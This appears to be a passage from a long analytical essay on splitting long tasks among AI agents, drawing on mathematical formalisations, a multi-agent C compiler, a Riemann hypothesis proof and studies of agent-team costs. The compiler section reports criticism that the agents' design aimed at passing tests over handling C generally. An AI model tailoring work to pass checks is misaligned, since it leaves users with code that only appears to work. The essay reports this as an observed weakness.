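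FormaTheoria covered far less of the classification than Axiom did, and it took seven months. But the two projects probably differed in models, budgets and number of agents, so we can't tell how much of Axiom's speed came from the blueprint. FormaTheoria also handed doubtful cases to people, but it still shows that agents can work out a very large dependency graph from papers that don't include one.

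### A C compiler

For most purposes, software has no equivalent of Lean's guarantee, but a compiler is unusually easy to test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch. He gave them the goal of compiling the Linux operating system. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000. On average, each session cost about $10 and added about 50 lines to the final program.

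Each agent ran in a loop without a manager agent to assign work, choosing whatever seemed the most obvious next problem and claiming it by adding a small file to the shared code. The tests largely determined which problem that was. Carlini stressed that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. To suit the agents' weaknesses, he made the tests print only a few lines, which saved room in the context window, and added a quick option that ran a small random sample, because agents would otherwise spend hours running the full set. Later in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

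This arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Compiling Linux was harder because it is one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini's solution used GCC, an established, working compiler. In each trial, GCC compiled a random selection of most of the files in Linux, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the files that the new compiler had handled. This let agents look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and the agents needed further tests to find those pairs. Carlini had split a single task into many small ones, but he could do this only because a finished compiler already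 existed.

The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, and it passed about 99% of the tests in most of the compiler suites Carlini tried. It also has serious limitations. Its code was too large for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so GCC had to compile that part. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, were still unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, the compiled programs ran less efficiently than GCC's with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

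Outside programmers found further faults. One of the first complaints was that on some computers the compiler couldn't handle "Hello, world", the traditional first program for beginners, because it didn't find the standard files the program needs. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler framework, was impressed overall and compared the result to a competent textbook implementation. He also thought parts of the design seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. This weakness is predictable when agents use tests to decide what to work on, since they have little reason to improve anything the tests don't measure.

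### Twenty times the measured horizon

The compiler was a far longer project than you would expect from METR's 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found a similar gap when he had agents work autonomously on very large software projects. In 2026 he estimated that horizons are around 20 times as long as on METR's suite for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require many new ideas.

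For Opus 4.6, this would mean a horizon of about 240 hours, or six working weeks. METR's uncertainty range for the model would run from under three weeks to about eight months. The same factor would turn GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week into 20 weeks, but nobody has shown that the factor stays constant as models improve.

A quick test helps so much because it lets an agent recover from its own bad judgment. Suppose only three in ten of an agent's changes improve a program. If the tests reliably identify those three, the agent can keep them and discard the rest, and the program will steadily improve. Without the tests, the agent would keep all ten and probably make the program worse. A project like this can take a person months even though no single decision has to be right the first time.

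The figure of 20 is a judgment from experience. It depends on guesses about how long such projects would take a person, and on what counts as finished. An expert might need months or considerably longer to write a compiler as good as GCC, but much less time to write one with the faults Carlini describes.

### How much the agents had to work out for themselves

| Project | Cheap checker | Blueprint or reference | Who split the work |
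|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | Lean | A published proof and a detailed account of it | Mathematicians at the top, agents below |
| Fermat, November | Lean | The same argument, with 59 milestones and 47 proved lemmas | Anthropic supplied the milestones, and agents did the rest |
| Finite simple groups | Lean | About 15,000 published pages and 108 milestones | Axiom's staff, with agents splitting the tasks further |
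| C compiler | Test suites and comparison with GCC | A well-documented language and existing compilers | Mostly agents, but Carlini for Linux |
| Greenblatt's projects | Yes, by choice | Mostly familiar methods | Agents |

Every project in the table had a checker that took little effort to use, so the table gives no evidence of what agents can do without one. The projects differ more in how much of the task breakdown people supplied. People supplied the most for the project Axiom completed in November, which formalised a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that the work's human contributors had already labelled every result and listed the earlier results each step relied on, so the agents had an explicit dependency graph to translate. In the August run on Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, the agents wrote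 nearly all of the graph themselves.

The two big formalisations are the strongest evidence that a huge project can consist of small steps with a clear map of how they depend on each other. For Fermat's Last Theorem, anyone can download the map and check it. But the work was not split among agents that each did one step and left. The step that took two hours instead of weeks was quick mainly because the agent had written a proof containing the hard part a few days earlier. The run also did not test whether people with as little context could have done the same.

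The August run is better evidence on whether AI can find the decomposition than Axiom's project is, because Axiom's staff made the first plan and had to reorganise the work when it stalled. Carlini's agents also chose most of their own tasks, but they needed a person's help when the tests no longer divided the problem into separate tasks. All of these agents were either following a route that people had already found or building something of a familiar kind. Discovering new mathematics, by contrast, requires a decomposition that isn't in the literature.

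The formalisations also show that agents can do tens of thousands of steps reliably enough when the checker is almost perfect. The compiler project had a good but incomplete checker, and its agents made rapid progress until they couldn't fix the remaining faults without causing others. In the previous section's formula for open errors, the rate of new errors (a) then rises along with the rate of repairs, so the total stops falling.

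The evidence on cost is favourable but incomplete. The Next Web calculates that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's list price, well below Buzzard's £1 million grant. That figure excludes input tokens and staff. The comparison is also inexact because the grant pays Buzzard's team to write general results that other mathematicians can read and reuse. Individuals may already be able to afford smaller projects. Anthropic researchers took three days to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes, using Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions. Carlini's $20,000 is probably less than a company would pay an engineer for the months it takes to write a compiler, although GCC is free for anyone who just needs a C compiler.

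## Which tasks resist being split?

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained why some complicated systems split cleanly into parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within each part but weak between parts. One example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room long before it does across the building. You can predict how one room will warm the next from its average temperature, without measuring every cubicle.

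A step in a task is easy to hand over if the rest of the project needs only a short summary of what happened in it. Marking 100 sums is an extreme case, because each marker can report a single total, and whoever marks the fortieth sum doesn't need to know anything about the first 39.

Finding a single bug is much harder to split. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. One person learns that it happens only on phones, another that it happens only on slow connections, and a third finds pairs of identical orders placed two seconds apart. Someone who sees all three clues could guess that impatient customers press the button again before the page responds, but no single clue is enough to suggest this. Until somebody has the explanation, nobody can tell which details a summary can safely leave out.

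Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If they have a 1% chance of a call each time they add a piece, Tempus has to do so about 2.3 million times for every finished watch, and Hora about 1,200 times.

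Hora's watches are just as complicated, but he designed them so that he can safely stop at certain stages. So whether a task can be split depends partly on how someone has set it up. In the Fermat project, a lemma that Lean had accepted stayed proved whatever happened elsewhere, and any later agent could build on it. Many projects have no natural stopping points like this.

### Understanding that takes months to build

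Steven Byrnes, the commenter who doubted that language models would ever invent a new kind of lidar, is a physicist who now works on AI safety and had done such work himself. In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he describes spending a month or two puzzling over how to think about an unusual design. By the end he had a large set of concepts specific to that device, and he relied on them to answer new questions quickly. If a colleague suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad effects and then start on ways to fix the bad ones.

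If 20 engineers each worked one day of that month instead, their notes could record that lower peak power affects the range. But a design with 40 adjustable quantities has 780 pairs of them, and any pair might interact. Someone who understands the device can work out whichever interaction they need without memorising all 780. Byrnes suspects that models have a similar limit, and that they can do things with knowledge in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that they can't do with knowledge in their context window. For example, no text would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. If he is right, better notes can't fully replace learning.

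Ngo replied that his framework already covers the case, because a month of novel lidar research is a one-month task and so requires a one-month AGI. He argued that testing an AI on the exact questions one expert has spent a month studying would be an unfair comparison. Byrnes answered that experts choose which unexplored areas to study, and that choosing well is an important ability in itself. Ngo's reply defends his definition, but he doesn't address whether several workers could split the month's work.

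A more useful reply is that engineers do take over half-finished designs. A successor wouldn't need to repeat the whole month, because the notes would contain the concepts that worked and could leave out most of the dead ends. If catching up took a week, engineers on two-week shifts could still make progress at half speed. If it took longer than a shift, Yudkowsky's objection about workers who run out of time partway through the textbook would apply. Physics students learn in a term what took physicists decades to discover, but from textbooks that teachers have improved for generations. The lidar notes would be a few days old, and their author might not yet know which concepts matter.

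In 2023, Byrnes also predicted that a month of research like this would be "forever beyond LLMs" without new algorithmic breakthroughs. He gave building new fields of mathematics as a similar case, so recent results in mathematics are a fair test of his view.

### Judgement without a quick test

A good test suite makes a large program easier to split into separate tasks, as well as easier to check. A programmer who changes one part can run the tests to find out whether anything else broke, without understanding the rest. Someone new to the project can therefore pick one failing test, fix the code that causes it to fail, confirm that the other tests still pass, and leave.

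When no quick test exists, someone has to judge whether the work is going well. Ryan Greenblatt used much the same scaffold for several kinds of project in early 2026, and his results show how much this matters. On two large software projects, the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. On small research projects in AI safety, they could complete pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. When he asked them to improve part of an AI system that people had already optimised heavily, they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week.

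On that last task, the agents were poor at finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly adjusted details for small gains, and lost a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish. In the safety projects, the biggest obstacle was what Greenblatt calls taste or judgment, meaning the ability to make good decisions when the right one isn't obvious. The agents made somewhat bad choices, or thought something was good when it wasn't. He could often compensate by making them work much more thoroughly, but this meant a lot of low-value work.

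Testing many ideas is a better substitute for good judgment about which to try when each test is quick. Suppose that only one of 20 ideas works. Testing them in random order takes 10.5 tests on average to find it. If each test takes a minute, judgment hardly matters. But if each test occupies a computing cluster for a week, the random search takes more than ten weeks on average, while a researcher whose first or second guess is usually right will usually finish within two. Giving each of 20 agents one idea doesn't help if they all have to share the cluster.

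No test exists for some decisions, such as which question is worth studying. Asking more copies of the model won't help much if they all tend to make the same bad choices.

Greenblatt's figures are one person's estimates from a handful of projects, and the models he used are no longer the best. He expected judgement to improve substantially more slowly than agents' general ability to get things done. The results in METR's November update are consistent with this, since every model still fell short on the evaluation-design tasks even though agents could by then finish a week's programming.

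### Context spread across a job

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asks why people still write their own emails. Most emails take a few minutes, and models could already do many software tasks that take an hour. The essay examines what stopped an AI from dealing with messages in its author's inbox.

| Email | What the AI lacked |
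|---|---|
| An invitation to talk about a possible job | Whether the author was interested, and when he was free |
| A follow-up on a shared project | What the two people had said in an earlier conversation |
| A request for feedback | Expertise in the specific topic |
| A request for advice about working in the field | What the research is like for the people who do it, and how Epoch works on the inside |

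Of these emails, only the request for feedback takes much skill to answer. The others are hard because the right reply depends on conversations and preferences from months before. A ten-minute email can therefore be part of a much longer task, though an observer couldn't tell from watching someone write it.

Epoch calls it absurd to conclude that an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, which would follow if every big task could be split into smaller ones. It gives two reasons. The pieces depend on context from the rest of the work, and splitting creates a problem of credit assignment, or working out which pieces deserve credit or blame for the result. If a client leaves after a year and 2,000 emails, it may be impossible to tell which emails drove the client away, and so impossible to check or correct them one at a time.

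Most of the missing information already exists, unlike Byrnes's lidar concepts, but it is in people's heads or in places the AI can't see. Some of it is easy to supply, for example by giving the AI access to a calendar. Epoch points out that supplying the rest might mean regularly recording in-person conversations, which raises privacy and security problems and would require people to accept having much of their day recorded.

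If a team makes its decisions in writing and gives the reasons, its work becomes easier to split. A new worker can find out why the project is as it is, and an agent can read years of such records much faster than a new employee could. But people leave a lot out of written records because everyone in the room already knows it, and an agent that takes over one step won't know what to ask for.

### Planning the split

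If Cotra is right that dividing up a six-month project might take two months, agents that can work for only two weeks would have to split the planning too.

Suppose that planning always takes a third as long as the work it divides. A six-month project takes about 1,000 working hours, so planning it takes 333. Planning how to divide those 333 hours takes 111, and planning how to divide the 111 takes 37. An agent that can manage 80-hour tasks could do the 37-hour job alone. It would divide the 111-hour job among other agents, their work would divide the 333-hour job, and that job would produce the project's plan. The three layers of planning would add about half to the original work, so having to plan the planning wouldn't necessarily make the project impractical to split.

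Planning seems harder to split than the work itself, and this is the weak point in the case for chaining short tasks. Planning a project largely means deciding how its parts will affect each other. If a project has 30 components, 30 agents can study one each. But there are 435 pairs of components, and an agent that decides where the boundary between two of them should go has to understand both. Somebody had to design Hora's watch so that it could be built in units of ten, and that designer had to think about the whole watch. In the experiments so far, planning has often been the part that was hard to split. Ought couldn't split the job of working out how to split questions, and Axiom's staff had to reorganise the remaining tasks when their agents stalled.

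A plan can be revised as the work proceeds, but the harder a step is to undo, the more of the plan has to be right before the work begins. Cursor's planners kept changing how they divided the browser as reports came in, so a bad boundary caused some rework but didn't make the project fail. Agents writing software can move the boundary between two components after a week and lose only that week's work, but researchers running a clinical trial can't choose a different comparison group after the patients have taken the drug.

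### Can insight be chained?

Cotra's one candidate for a task that really takes a year was struggling with a hard mathematical conjecture. The formalisation projects don't test whether that kind of work can be split, because their agents followed proofs that people had already found. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because nobody has proved it yet.

Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to a simple estimate. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced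 that he and Claude had proved Riemann's hypothesis.

What this tells us about splitting depends on how they found the proof.

| How the insight arrived | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| In one long line of thought | A better model can do some long tasks without anyone splitting them |
| In one of many parallel attempts | The hard part fits into a single attempt, even if most attempts fail |
| Through a planned division into steps | Discovery can be split, as well as the writing-up of known results |

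Parallel attempts can make a rare success likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the idea a task needs, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. But if the idea takes longer to develop than any single attempt lasts, all 300 will fail.

### Claude's attempt in August

Claude had already tried to prove the hypothesis once, in August 2026. It failed, but it showed that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line than mathematicians had known, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product. According to TechSpot, the human input was mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to "believe in itself". But according to the paper, which Claude signed as its author, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while the argument and its verification are the model's. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that the problem had needed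 a real new idea and that this result seemed to provide one.

Agents can divide up the work around a discovery, as they did here. In Anthropic's annotated record of one of the agents, an orchestrating session sends it messages, other copies of Claude act as referees, and the agent keeps its notes and draft proofs in files. This setup is much like the scaffolds used to build Cursor's browser. But the record leaves out the model's private reasoning and shows only how long each silence lasted, so we don't know whether the key idea came together gradually in the notes or all at once during one long silence.

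### The proof in November

The fullest account of the November proof is Alpöge's own letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he set the direction, to combine two very different ideas from a simpler "toy" version of the problem, and then guided the work to the right full-scale counterpart. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him, with tens of contributions that left him in awe.

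He gives one example, which builds on a method of Sergei Stepanov's. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Proving it comes down to showing that a certain set of points can't be too large. Stepanov's trick was to construct a polynomial that equals zero at every one of the points, many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has at least m repeated zeros at each of N points, then

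$$N \cdot m \le d, \quad\text{so}\quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 50 distinct zeros if each is repeated 20 times. The repeats keep this limit low, and we detect them by taking derivatives. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at 3. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so this method doesn't carry over to them directly.

Drawing on ideas from the toy version, Alpöge and Claude tried replacing the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that, for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should be √X lifts long. For primes up to a million, that means 1,000 lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

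The suggestion is short, but it wouldn't have made sense to a worker who hadn't followed the toy version, the analogy with Stepanov and the choice of theta lifts. Like Byrnes's instant answers about his lidar, it relied on what came before, which is probably why it was quick.

The letter's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November, so the proof doesn't look like the product of a single burst of thought. Alpöge and Claude worked out the route as they went, apparently without a written plan, and Alpöge knew the project from beginning to end. The proof is therefore poor evidence that a chain of workers who each had little context could have found it. Many parallel attempts may also have played a part. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't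 disclosed how much computing power he used.

On a larger scale, the field did work in stages. The announcement came from OpenAI, a rival company. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes another result from October, an AI proof of a weaker statement: the zeros lie in a band around the line, though not necessarily all on it. Human experts had already worked through that proof. A published theorem is like one of Hora's finished units, because anyone can use it without having been there when it was made. Mathematicians have always chained insights in this way, but it is still uncertain how small each step can be.

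### How far the result reaches

Some critics give most of the credit to the human partner. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. Alpöge's letter supports the claim that he guided it, but nobody has reported a comparable run without him, so it's unclear whether his guidance was necessary. The August result suggests that Claude can find new ideas with much less help, though on a smaller problem.

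Marcus is more convincing when he says that other fields have nothing like Lean and Mathlib. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, and a computer can check a proof of it. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, and *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that several checking programs accepted them. An attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People can be sure that the proof is right before anyone has understood all of it. A company has no similar way to check that it has chosen the right product, and Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding.

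The proof also required the taste to pick a toy problem worth pursuing, and Alpöge says he made that choice. So the result is strong evidence that AI can contribute deep ideas once someone has chosen a good direction, but weaker evidence that it can choose the direction itself.

The proof counts against Byrnes's prediction because Claude was building on concepts that were only weeks old, in an area with no close precedent on the internet. Byrnes could reply that the training methods developed since 2023 are the breakthroughs he said were needed, or that the concepts were mostly Alpöge's. Mathematicians also can't yet say whether the proof contains ideas useful elsewhere. Even so, the "forever" in Byrnes's prediction now looks much too strong.

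A task that takes a person a year may also not need splitting. A context window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, about as many as a person would write in a year by filling ten pages with notes every working day. A person's notes leave out most of what the person has learned, and models don't use everything in a long window equally well. But if Claude suggested the chain of √X lifts in a session that still contained the earlier work, it didn't need a handover to convey the understanding behind that suggestion. As models get better at using long sessions, some projects that now need careful division could become single tasks.

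## What does splitting a task cost?

Suppose three agents build a booking website for a library. One writes the database, another writes the web pages, and the third tests the result. The first agent must write a note explaining how the database stores dates, and the second must read it. If the note is unclear, 3/4 may mean 3 April in the database and 4 March on the web page, and somebody has to find the conflict and redo the work. Both agents may also write the same date-conversion function. The tester has to wait until the others finish something. Handovers and repeated or conflicting work add labour, while waiting mostly adds time.

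### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the most time that extra workers can save:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{k}}$$

Here s is the share of the work that the workers can't divide, and k is the number of workers. If a 100-hour job has s = 0.1 and k = 45, one worker spends ten hours on the part that can't be divided, and all 45 finish the other 90 hours of work in two hours. The job takes 12 hours, so 45 workers are only about eight times as fast as one. Adding more workers can never make them more than ten times as fast.

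Bigger jobs may gain more from splitting. If the indivisible part stays at ten hours but the rest grows from 90 hours to 990, the same 45 workers finish in 32 hours, about 31 times as fast as one worker. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions this counterpoint to Amdahl, known as Gustafson's law. It fits Cotra's observation that the longest projects nearly always go to teams. But if planning grows with the project, the indivisible part will grow too.

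Amdahl's formula leaves out handovers and mistakes, so real teams should do worse than it predicts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of different sizes and found that even on highly parallel tasks, the speed-up was well below Amdahl's limit. When each step depended on the one before, adding agents hardly helped.

Poor scheduling can make the waiting much worse. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided the program's commands among 20 helpers and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they could have two hours. Only two helpers had reported back by the deadline, and the main agent never combined or tested the pieces. The result passed 92 of 440 tests.

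Agents can also waste resources while they wait. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Who has to talk to whom

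Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, observed in 1975 that the number of communication paths grows much faster than the team. With k people, the number of pairs who might need to talk is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

Three people form three pairs, 45 form 990, and 1,000 form 499,500. This is one reason adding people to a late software project can make it later.

Most of those pairs don't need to talk if the team has a hierarchy. When each worker reports to one manager, a team of 45 needs only 44 links and a team of 1,000 needs 999. Cursor's tree of planners works this way. But everyone can end up waiting for the person or agent at the top. Lin reports that Cursor once had a single agent check and merge the work of hundreds of others, and removed that agent because it had become an obvious bottleneck.

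Agents can also avoid communicating in pairs by recording their results in a shared graph or database and looking up only what they need, as they did in both formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem. Agents on the same computer may still compete for its resources. According to Martin, more than half of Anthropic's 100-agent runs on a single machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine.

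*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) compares teams of one to 32 agents building web applications to find the most efficient team size. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew. For example, eight agents using 100,000 tokens each would use four times as many in total as one agent using 200,000.

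Wu and colleagues also tried a design based on Brooks's "surgical team", in which specialists work mainly through a coordinator. It did about as well as other team designs and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

### Repeated and conflicting work

Splitting a task between agents can make it more likely to fail when each agent knows only part of the requirements. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested this with pairs of conflicting requirements for the same code. A single agent that knew both requirements and had the right tests succeeded 98% of the time. Two agents that each knew one requirement and worked separately succeeded 38% of the time, even with the tests.

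Much of that gap disappeared when the second agent started from the first one's finished code, and the two agents together used only 12 to 18% more tokens than a single agent. This is encouraging for chains, in which agents work one after another. But the test involved one handover, and a long project might need hundreds. Chains also save no time, because the agents take turns.

Splitting a task can cost more or less than leaving it whole, depending on how the work is divided. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), giving agents separate files cost 44% more than having one agent write the program in sequence, and saved no time. The agents made conflicting assumptions about how their files would fit together and had to rewrite parts. A method that kept closely connected files together took 45% less time than the single agent, cost 28% less and passed more tests. The saving may have come from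 agents rereading less code. The programs were small and took minutes, so the experiment doesn't show that planners can divide a large project equally well.

Copies of the same model are especially likely to duplicate work because they tend to have the same ideas. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a game at once, 18 of them created a branch of the code called "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive. More than half chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have discussed their plans.

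Newer models have fewer conflicts. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. In the largest teams, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 agents merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working extensively on each other's files. All the games were bad, and Anthropic didn't have a single agent build one for comparison, so we can't tell whether any team was worth the expense.

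### Teams against single agents

Li and colleagues did make that comparison for large programs. They ran three commercial coding agents with and without the ability to start helpers. In one set of 26 tasks, the agents had to build a complete program from a written description:

| Coding agent | Programs completed, alone / with helpers | Tokens in millions, alone / with helpers | Minutes, alone / with helpers |
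|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 9 / 15 | 2.9 / 8.0 | 9.4 / 9.9 |
| Claude Code | 15 / 17 | 6.5 / 8.6 | 34.3 / 39.0 |
| Kimi Code | 15 / 12 | 2.2 / 2.7 | 18.4 / 24.4 |

Codex benefited most from helpers, but used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the agents finished sooner with helpers. On short repairs to existing software, helpers often made results worse. Claude Code completed 83% of the repairs alone and 59% with helpers. Across all the tasks, agents with helpers used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as they did alone, depending on the agent.

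Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a similar test with newer models and 50 web applications. Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons. At medium reasoning effort, a GPT-6 Sol team scored 84.9% for $3.07 per application, while a single agent scored 77.6% for $1.22. At maximum reasoning effort, the single agent scored 89% for $4.82.

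The most expensive team, which used Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, cost $122 per application, compared with $23.77 for one agent, and took more than twice as long. Most of the extra cost of these teams came from rereading. The scaffold sends a model its context again with every call, so each agent's copy of the instructions and notes adds to the cost at every step, not only when the agent takes over. Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, while the single agent read 55 million. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises developers on when to use fewer helpers and move their work back into the main agent.

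Teams do better when the pieces of a task are nearly independent. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. Running Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working independently in assigned areas found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

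The team found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But roughly half of the team's finds were in parts of the code that the independent agents weren't searching. In the core code, which both groups searched, they found about the same number per token. Coordination therefore seems to have reduced efficiency very little, and its main benefit was that the team could choose where to look. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, and the independent agents found nine that the team missed, even though the team's search was much larger.

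### What happens when the budgets are equal?

A team that uses five times as many tokens as a single agent might do better only because of the extra tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares single agents with four kinds of team on the same token budget. The table shows each kind of team's average score relative to the single agents', from worst to best.

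| Task | Change in score when a team did it |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The financial questions split naturally into parts. One agent could read the news, another could read company filings, and a third could study the effects on operations. In Minecraft, each action changed what the agent could do next. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team divided this work among three agents, but only the third had a necessary job. The first researched the recipe, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

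Teams also helped less on tasks that a single agent could already do fairly well. Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents tended to lower the score when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%. This pattern was weaker once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. If it holds, teams will help less on any given task as models improve.

The budgets were very small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about seven turns, or roughly 670 tokens per turn. A team with a central coordinator took about 28 turns, which left about 170 tokens for each. The first Fermat team averaged around 200,000 output tokens per theorem. The experiment shows what happens when agents divide a small budget, but on a long project each agent can have plenty of tokens.

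*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams given the same budget of thinking tokens. The questions required linking several facts, such as where the founder of the company that made a certain car was born. Single agents did at least as well as teams at all but the smallest budget. With 500 thinking tokens, a DeepSeek model answered 38% of one set of questions correctly alone, 33% when agents worked in sequence and 30% when they worked in parallel. Some Gemini teams scored higher than single agents, but the budget setting didn't reliably control how many thinking tokens Gemini used.

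They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let C be everything that one agent can see, M a message that it writes from C, and Y the right answer. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who has C could write the same message and answer from that, so having C can't be a disadvantage. The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything it sees. If a long context distracts it, a short summary may help. Nor does the theorem compare a team with a single agent that has seen less, as when several agents read different company filings.

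Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how much accuracy a group can lose when its members have to pool what they know. Four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. After a discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Better models can evidently reduce this loss greatly.

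### Why the claim needs a limit on labour

A claim that a task can be split into short steps should include a limit on the total work. Without one, almost any project with a reliable test could be split into steps of a few seconds. Each worker would type a random string of characters and run the test, until eventually somebody typed a working program. If this blind search counted as splitting the task, the claim would mean little more than that somebody can check the result.

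Blind search takes an enormous amount of labour. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters, so a trillion people trying one each per second would need about 630 million years to try them all. A limit on total labour rules this out. One proposed limit, for use with the decomposed time horizon, is about 100 times the labour the task would normally take, which would allow about 100,000 hours for a 1,000-hour project.

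This leaves plenty of room for the ordinary overhead of splitting a task. Suppose workers spend half of each shift catching up, which doubles the labour. If planning adds half again, and three people do every step so that someone can compare their answers, the total is nine times the normal amount. Even Vals AI's most expensive team cost only about five times as much as a single agent.

The limit of 100 times one person's labour is a judgement, and a different limit could change the conclusion for some tasks. In Ought's trials with SAT questions, groups of seven to ten people took roughly 12 times as long as one person. If everyone worked the whole time, they used between 84 and 120 times the labour, so only the smaller groups were within the limit. One argument for such a high limit is that AI labour can be far cheaper than human labour. If an agent's work costs a hundredth as much as a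 person's, a chain that uses 100 times the labour costs about the same as one person.

The limit also allows up to 100 complete attempts at a task, so with a good checker, an AI that usually fails could succeed just by trying again. To find out whether splitting helps, researchers would have to give a single agent the same budget and let it restart the whole task as many times as that budget allows.

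## What do human checkpoints add?

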